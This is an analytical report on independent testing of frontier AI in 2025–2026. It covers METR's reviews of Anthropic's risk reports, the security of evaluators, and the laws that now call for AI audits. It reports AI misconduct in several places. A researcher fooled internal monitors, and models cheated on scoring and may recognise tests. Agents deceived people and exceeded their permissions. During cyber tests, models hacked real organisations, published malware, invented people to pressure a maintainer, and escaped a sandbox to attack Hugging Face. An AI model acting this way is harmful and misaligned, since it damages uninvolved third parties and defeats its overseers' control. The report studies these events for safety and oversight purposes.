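Anthropic has revised other reports while METR was reviewing them. An early draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR said that Anthropic had addressed many of its objections, though some of the remaining issues were new. METR also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about its redactions. METR still thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely and accepted the low risk rating. In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of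 Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the second.

METR's reviews have improved Anthropic's arguments, but METR did not reject a rating in either the 2025 review or the one from May 2026. The models may have been safe enough, or the reviewers may have found it easier to criticise a survey than to tell a company that its model was dangerous. There have been too few reviews to tell which explanation is right.

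### The August report and the pace of research

By August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. The company also disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that it had not noticed for eleven months.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, so they could check the company's reasoning but had little chance of finding facts it had left out. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarised METR's view of the report as questioning the methodology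 while affirming that the risk was low.

METR had far more information for the section on automated research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks on an investigation at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

In August, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of the work (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In November, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (The Indian Express, *How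 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

These two claims are compatible. If AI accounted for 60% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the pace to only about 1.5 times the earlier rate. Anthropic was also writing about the summer, and two more of its internal models finished training between August and October.

The more direct disagreement is over Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as saying that, from her reading of METR's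 report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked to have been crossed already.

Anthropic probably already knew much of this. About six weeks earlier, the company had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

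The investigation was more informative for everyone else. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when the Mythos models arrived. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend, and only someone with inside access could have collected them.

Some of the other evidence is weak. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR got this figure from interviews and informal Slack polls, although in May it had been sceptical that employees could judge such effects accurately. If staff did become 12 times as productive while progress on benchmarks only doubled, most of the work they sped up can't have been limiting progress. They may also have overestimated their productivity gains.

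Readers can't check most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, and added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much".

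McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security measures. That would be a significant response, though he did not say METR's findings had prompted it or would lead the company to slow down.

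### Monitors that outsiders could fool

Outsiders have most clearly found something new when attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR considers several of the vulnerabilities novel, which presumably means that Anthropic hadn't known about them.

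The researcher had one large advantage over a model because nobody was monitoring the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. METR thinks Anthropic's monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered those as well. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Anthropic's defence depended on models continuing to do their difficult thinking in readable text.

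In October 2026 METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, this time with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In three weeks the two testers found several novel vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Government institutes have also found weaknesses in safeguards, and Anthropic says it fixed some of them.

Testing monitors suits outsiders. The engineer who designed a monitor may not think of the attacks an outsider tries first, and the results leave little to dispute because the monitor either flags an attack or misses it. The developer also gains from learning about a hole it can repair without delaying a product. Acting on an evaluator's conclusion that a model is too dangerous to release would cost the developer much more.

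METR's broader assessment of four companies that spring relied partly on incidents the companies had reported to it privately. Each company therefore already knew some of the facts, but METR could compare the companies. It found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions when they faced hard tasks. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A single company could have reached this conclusion about itself, but it would have struggled to show that its competitors had the same problem.

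### Measuring what a model can do

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced a result that is hard to use because it depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours under one way of scoring cheating and more than 270 hours under another.

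Cheating can have such a large effect because the time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model honestly completes 30% of the longest tasks and passes another 40% by cheating. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate on those tasks is 30% and its horizon is shorter than they are. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than any task in the set, so the evaluator has to extrapolate.

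METR did not consider its figures robust. The cheating may be the more useful finding, since a model that exploits the scoring in a test may also exploit loopholes in the instructions people give it. OpenAI released the model, and there is no public sign that METR's result affected the decision.

Outside review can be more effective before a developer's experiment finishes than after. METR was among the outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment on gpt-oss. OpenAI adopted some of the reviewers' recommendations, which partly corrected its method before it released the models in August 2025. But the reviewers were improving OpenAI's test, and an independent repeat might have caught mistakes that they could not find by reading about it.

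SecureBio's virology test gave developers a comparison they had lacked between models and human experts on difficult practical questions. In results published in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, now an old model, scored about 44%. The low human score shows how hard the questions are, and a model that beats it is not necessarily better than a virologist at laboratory work. But the result does suggest that a model could advise people on problems that many specialists can't solve from memory and a web search.

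The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network, which is harder than exploiting one flaw. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network may also be easier to attack than one with an alert security team.

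The institute's result probably confirmed what Anthropic already believed. In the reply that thezvi reproduces, Dario Amodei says the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He presents this as a costly choice and doesn't credit an outside test. Outside confirmation was still useful, because a company that calls its own model too dangerous for general release can sound as though it is advertising.

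### Late results and models that recognise tests

Outside testers usually start after the developer has been studying a model for some time, and can have as little as a week before its release. They are likely to miss problems that take three weeks to find, as the ones in Anthropic's monitors did. Slower reviews can be more thorough, but they can arrive after the model is no longer the company's best. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, after the company had finished training two more.

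*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), argues that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Developers have this problem too. Anthropic turned to its staff survey in February after models had reached the top of its own tests.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In its August report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case on misalignment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also concedes that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks. In 2025, the company argued that a model would have few strategic reasons to pretend to be less capable. METR disagreed, because a misaligned model could benefit from misleading researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better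 opportunity.

The case for a second opinion is weaker if the model recognises both the developer's and the evaluator's artificial tests, because both may then miss the same problem. Using different methods helps only if the model fails to recognise at least one of them as a test. In its assessment of the four companies, METR put little weight on benchmarks of misbehaviour and staged demonstrations. It relied more on real incidents, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own attempts to break their safeguards. Outsiders can get most of that evidence only from the developer.

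### Do the results stop releases?

There are few, if any, known cases of a developer withholding a frontier model because of an outside test. The best-documented effects are smaller, such as a revised paragraph in a risk report, a changed experiment or a patched safeguard. These may reduce risk, but they don't change whether the developer releases the model.

Developers have stopped releases because of their own tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's staff could see this while the model was still private. An outside evaluator who found the same problem a week before launch would be asking the company to abandon a date that customers and investors might already expect.

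Outside testing can be useful even if outsiders rarely find problems that developers missed. Suppose 100 serious problems arise across many models, and the developers find 80 of them first. If outsiders find half of the remaining 20, they make only 10 of the 90 discoveries but halve the number of problems that reach the public. The developers may also have found more of the 80 because they knew someone would check. Nobody has measured either effect, and outsiders' rare discoveries could also mean that their testing adds very little.

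Secrecy makes it harder to judge how much outside tests influence developers. A developer that quietly delays a model after a bad outside result may never announce the reason, and one that ignores the result has even less reason to mention it. A developer could provide stronger evidence by writing down its intended decision before the evaluator reports, then publishing both that decision and any change. METR's two versions of its May review allow a similar comparison for Anthropic's wording, because the differences between them show which objections METR expected the company to act on. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a decision to release a model.

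## What can go wrong when more groups run dangerous tests?

Outside tests can themselves cause harm. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of several real organisations, and hackers attacked METR, possibly to reach the models it works with. Each new evaluator is another place where similar incidents could happen.

A group that tests for biological risks may hold a list of the points where weapon-makers get stuck, along with the correct answers. It may also have a login for a model that answers any request, and know when a developer's next model is due. The developer can cancel a stolen login, but nobody can take back leaked answers. If each group holding the answers had, for illustration, a 2% chance of leaking them in any year, one group would have about a 10% chance of a leak within five years, and ten groups would have about a 64% chance of at least one. Real groups differ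 a lot in how careful they are, but adding a careless group raises the risk however careful the others are.

### METR's rules and its two near-misses

METR says it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, staff use an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda", and call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the people working on that evaluation can see what the model writes, and they use a private copy of METR's analysis code.

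New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them about meeting titles on the screen outside a room, and about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Even telling a friend that METR doesn't have a certain model can be a leak, since the friend may draw conclusions the next time the answer is "no comment". METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

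These rules were in place in February 2026, but they did not prevent a theft in March, which METR (2026) later disclosed. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a software flaw left the server open to the internet for several days. A thief took a key for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses very large amounts of credit. The developer had supplied the credits free, so METR had no bill to alert it and no natural limit on spending.

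The thief had access for three weeks to models that anyone could buy. METR also holds keys to models without safeguards, and three weeks with one of those would have been much more dangerous. METR's internal barriers limited the damage because the researcher had no access to those keys.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. While it investigated, it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data. Around the same time, it had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results, which was meant to hold only harmless material but also contained some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered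 the flaw or read anything private.

METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Most new evaluators would have less money than METR to spend on security, but would be just as attractive to a thief if they held the same keys.

### Irregular's test environment

In both of METR's incidents, people attacked an evaluator. In hacking tests run by the security company Irregular, the models attacked outsiders.

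Anthropic disclosed the first cases on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a simulated network that Irregular had built. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April.

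Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

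Other developers had used the same environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains what went wrong. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company name doesn't belong to a real company, but this time it missed a little-known website. Developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each evaluation involves thousands of runs. Monitoring was difficult because a hacking test is supposed to be full of suspicious activity. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have about a 39%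 chance of producing at least one incident.

Irregular traces the later disclosures to a single test scenario. This fits the attacks on the company with the unlucky name, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios. The connection was open in all three. Irregular built the environment and was responsible for sealing it. Anthropic could also have checked the connection before the tests began and read the records sooner. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

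Irregular's mistake affected several developers because they had all hired the company. If developers had had more evaluators to choose from, the mistake might have affected fewer of them, but each evaluator would have had its own environment to secure. Lack of money probably doesn't explain the mistake, since Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery.

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January. Anthropic had missed the records of this test in its first search and found them while collecting material for METR to review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The first known attack therefore happened about six months before either company realised that the connection was open.

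Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributed them to the model believing a false statement about its environment. But in Anthropic's later experiments, Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers gave it clearer signs that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been too ready to explain away such signs and too willing to do harm to finish the task. Its tests before release had not shown that the problem was this serious.

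### Internet access left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own test environment. In late July it tested seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

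In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5's 17 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two came from one of its 35. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent had left behind. An evaluator that tests several developers' models side by side can therefore let one model's misbehaviour help another model misbehave.

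The institute was responsible for the open connection and said it had not reconsidered the practice quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to keep their attacks off the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a later investigation, whose results the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. When Anthropic restarted the test from a point shortly before the attack, Mythos 5 attacked the project in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The institute found that Mythos 5 often carried on after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

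### The largest incident was a developer's own

OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, whereas in Irregular's tests the connection was already open. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

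A developer that stopped using outside testers would therefore still face this risk. It would have fewer test environments to secure, but its own could still fail. OpenAI's did, even though OpenAI has more money and security staff than almost any evaluator. At least one outside tester, METR, found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also led to the discovery of the incidents in Irregular's tests. Anthropic began its review in response two days later, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Irregular's connection might have stayed open longer. The UK institute found its own incident separately, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers.

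### What stopped and what started again

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and says it has fixed the fault. The UK institute ended all its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, stopped related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It now requires a positive reason for turning on internet access, and is adding monitors that can block an agent during a test. OpenAI promised to review how it approves the use of internet access and weakened safeguards in outside tests.

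*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had paused internal and external cyber evaluations, along with some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. It had resumed the evaluations by the end of August. Most of the training had also resumed, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

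Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of rules. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. The prompt must tell the model not to use the internet, not just that it has no access. Evaluators must check that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for other ways in. They must also monitor each run in real time and end it if the model acts outside the test's limits.

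If Irregular had followed these rules, it would probably have prevented the incidents or stopped them early. But the checks take time, and an evaluator with 48 hours to deliver results will be tempted to rush the checks. A developer that wants safe tests will have to give evaluators access earlier or accept fewer tests.

### A matrix of access and risk

Researchers had tried to map the dangers of outside testing before any of these disclosures. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents a matrix from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The researchers drew on 39 experts, mainly through three workshops in late 2025, and had support from Google.

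Each row of the matrix is a kind of access, and each column is something that could go wrong. A rating is high if an attack would be significantly harder without that access. It is medium if the access helps substantially but isn't the main means of attack, and low if it helps only a little. The ratings therefore don't measure the probability of an attack or the damage it would do.

If a biosecurity group has been questioning an unreleased model and now wants to fine-tune it, for example, the developer can compare two rows.

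| What could go wrong | Questioning the model | Changing the model, including fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | High |
| Getting around its safeguards | High | High |
| Using the model to do harm | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium |
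| Access that continues after the test | Medium | High |

The risk of a group getting around the safeguards is already rated high when it can only ask questions, so fine-tuning adds less to that risk than one might expect. It mainly adds the risks of tampering, use of the altered model to do harm, and access that continues after the test. Hurel and colleagues suggest a sealed environment for fine-tuning, and logins that expire automatically. The developer could also give the group a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards, so that the group would still learn what it wanted to know but no tampering could reach the public version. The second row also covers more intrusive changes than fine-tuning, so its ratings may overstate the risk for a group that can only submit training examples.

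The matrix is less useful for the July incidents. Hurel and colleagues focus on human attackers and human error, and mostly set aside models that misbehave by themselves. They give no rating for accidents in the row for the tools and connections around a model. Their list of precautions also assigns every technical measure to the developer, although Irregular and the UK institute ran their own test environments. They describe the matrix as unfinished and its ratings as indicative. The matrix needs at least one more column, for harm that the model does to people outside the test.

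### Weighing another evaluator

The benefit of each additional evaluator probably shrinks faster than the risk it adds. In the earlier example, outsiders found half of the 20 serious problems that developers had missed. If each new group finds half of the problems still left, the first finds ten, the second five and the third two or three. But the third group needs as many logins and secrets as the first. It makes little sense to give a tenth group an unsafeguarded model to repeat a test nine others have done, but a group that examines a neglected danger may find as much as a first evaluator would.

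The known damage so far is modest compared with what these tests are meant to prevent. Models stole data from a few organisations and, in one case, deleted records. This is serious for those organisations, which never agreed to take part, but no thief got an unsafeguarded model or the answers to a weapons test in any of these incidents. The failed tests also revealed how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave, which Anthropic's own checks had not shown. However, a properly sealed test with the same mixed signals could have revealed this without harming anyone.

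The risk also depends on the kind of test. A group that reviews a developer's methods may not need access to the model. A biology test needs secrecy, but the model usually doesn't need internet access to answer the questions. Hacking tests are the hardest to contain, because they give a model with weakened safeguards both tools and an instruction to attack. There is a good case for leaving hacking tests to a few organisations that can monitor every run, while many more groups do the other work.

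## Are there enough evaluators for what law and politics now ask of them?

In 2026 lawmakers and the White House asked for much more outside scrutiny of frontier developers, but mostly for compliance audits or adequacy assessments rather than red-teaming. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety rules, and an adequacy assessment judges whether those rules are good enough. An accountant could do much of a compliance audit but couldn't help test a model's virology capabilities, so there could be plenty of one kind of evaluator and a serious shortage of another.

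### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls most clearly for capability tests by outsiders. Companies that sign it must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. It allows exceptions, including one for a company that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. NPR reports that EU law only recommends outside evaluation, which can also be right because signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign can try to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

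Illinois's new law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. It applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and neither California nor New York required such audits in July 2026.

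The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed the safety framework it must publish, but doesn't have to test a model. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Existing frameworks commit companies to little outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's, which provides for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for it "when available and feasible". Under OpenAI's wording, a shortage of evaluators would be a valid reason not to use one.

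California has worked on the supply of evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CNBC, one law sets up a framework for independent verification organisations (private bodies that a government licenses to check AI companies' safety), and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry can help developers find qualified auditors, but it doesn't train new ones. CNBC doesn't mention any requirement for developers to hire these organisations or auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bills.

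Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September, promising to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. A company could apparently keep that promise by hiring an accounting firm to check its procedures, without letting anyone test a model for dangerous capabilities. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

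The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require more than any of these. As introduced, it would require a yearly compliance audit of every large frontier developer. The largest would also have to retain a licensed verifier for a continuing adequacy assessment. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, and would report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to propose their own benchmarks and methods, so verifiers might well test models, but the bill prescribes no particular test.

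| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for | When | Capability tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Outside evaluators to run model evaluations | In use since 2025 | Yes, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yearly compliance audit | From 1 January 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers and auditors | A framework and a registry | Signed September 2026 | None reported |
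| White House Accord | Six signatories | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026 | The company can choose |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yearly compliance audit | One year after enactment | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier | One year after the first licence for a verifier with capacity | The verifier proposes its methods |

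The FRONTIER Act has not become law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined AI package in December.

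The original bill would also have displaced the Illinois audit law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the other lead sponsor. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand. Ten days later she had not released the revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

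Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors have little time left (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ted Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). For now, Illinois's measure appears to be the only one of these American measures that will force a developer to hire an auditor.

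### How many evaluators that would take

Few companies both train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so the Illinois law will probably create work for only a few audit teams. Capability tests could take more people because developers need new tests for each model. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

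Suppose six developers each release a major model every two months. Those 36 releases a year would need 720 working days of testing for each kind of danger. A team works about 230 days a year, so just over three teams could cover biology and as many again could cover hacking, which isn't many people. But developers don't space their releases evenly, and three teams would not be enough if five companies wanted results in the same fortnight.

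Evaluators usually get much less than 20 days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit and ended up with four days, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. With more staff, SecureBio could have run more tests at once, but it still couldn't have spent a week studying one result before designing the next test.

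Andrew Freedman of the policy non-profit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of "a few dozens" of organisations worldwide. Many of them are tiny, and even METR has fewer than 50 staff. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the system of evaluators is "not robust enough right now".

Rules against conflicts of interest make hiring harder. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their career.

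Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long it takes to train an evaluator, and the time must depend heavily on what the person already knows. In 2023 Anthropic recommended spending a hundred hours with a model, which is less than three weeks of full-time work, but a virologist needs years in a laboratory before that. Teaching existing virologists about language models is therefore probably the quickest way to get more biology testers. Embedded evaluators also need to know how a developer's internal systems work, which they can learn only by working inside the developer, and very few outsiders have done so.

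### What separates today's assessments from full audits

Extra staff would close only part of the gap between current practice and the audits that Brundage and colleagues want. In January 2026 they compared the two on nine dimensions. Their comparison covers assessments of companies' technical systems, because they knew of no established precedents for assessing an AI company's risk culture or internal processes.

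| Dimension | Outside assessment in January 2026 | Full auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent, with details left to private agreements | Standard public reports with justified redactions |
| Access | Mostly what any customer gets, plus a few deeper pilots | Comparable to that of a trusted engineer inside the company |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical industries |
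| Standardisation | Early norms and one-off contracts | Clear professional norms, with incentives to follow them |
| Continuous monitoring | Single snapshots that go out of date at an unknown rate | Constant checks that downgrade old findings as systems change |
| Scope | Mainly what individual models can do | The whole organisation, including security and governance |
| Scale | A few developers that volunteer | Every frontier developer |
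| Independence | Evaluators rely on the company's goodwill | Access and income are safe whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialised groups and state agencies | Many public and private evaluators, both specialists and generalists |

Rigour and maturity depend largely on having more skilled people. Access, independence and scale depend on what developers agree to or what the law requires of them. Continuous monitoring needs both developers that give evaluators ongoing access and enough evaluators to use it.

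Some of this has changed since January. METR now has close to the level of access at Anthropic that Brundage and colleagues want, but this covers only one evaluator and one company. The White House Accord may lead developers that had done little outside testing to do more, though it will still be voluntary.

Poor access to models also wastes evaluators' staff time. Brundage and colleagues list software faults that appear only after a benchmark has run for hours, very low request limits, and models that developers update mid-test, which can invalidate earlier results. If such problems take up a third of a ten-person team's time, the team does the work of fewer than seven people.

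### Capacity or access?

In an online discussion in 2024, people at Anthropic and METR argued over which shortage mattered more. An Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no third party that could carry out a strong audit of the company. He said Anthropic was paying for new evaluators to help the field grow, and denied that the company lacked ambition.

METR conceded that it was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading lab at short notice. But it thought the labs' unwillingness to share access and information was the larger obstacle, especially for work that needed little labour, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or placing one METR employee inside a lab to observe. METR also expected that if it was too busy to run a test for a lab with which it had a formal agreement, both would want to say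 so publicly so that nobody blamed the lab.

Events in 2026 mostly support METR. One METR researcher found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks inside the company. METR had suggested a similarly small arrangement two years earlier, when it had about 20 employees, so a shortage of people is unlikely to have prevented it. In November OpenAI gave METR a narrower task than METR had proposed, and the developer also chose to give SecureBio four days with Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators get rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

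The Anthropic employee was right about the state of the field, though. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. That doesn't show evaluators were incapable of it, since they could hardly have learned to audit a company's internal systems without seeing any.

The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face suffered from both shortages. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The three evaluators also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could have fixed the first problem by granting more access, but that would have given the evaluators even more material to analyse.

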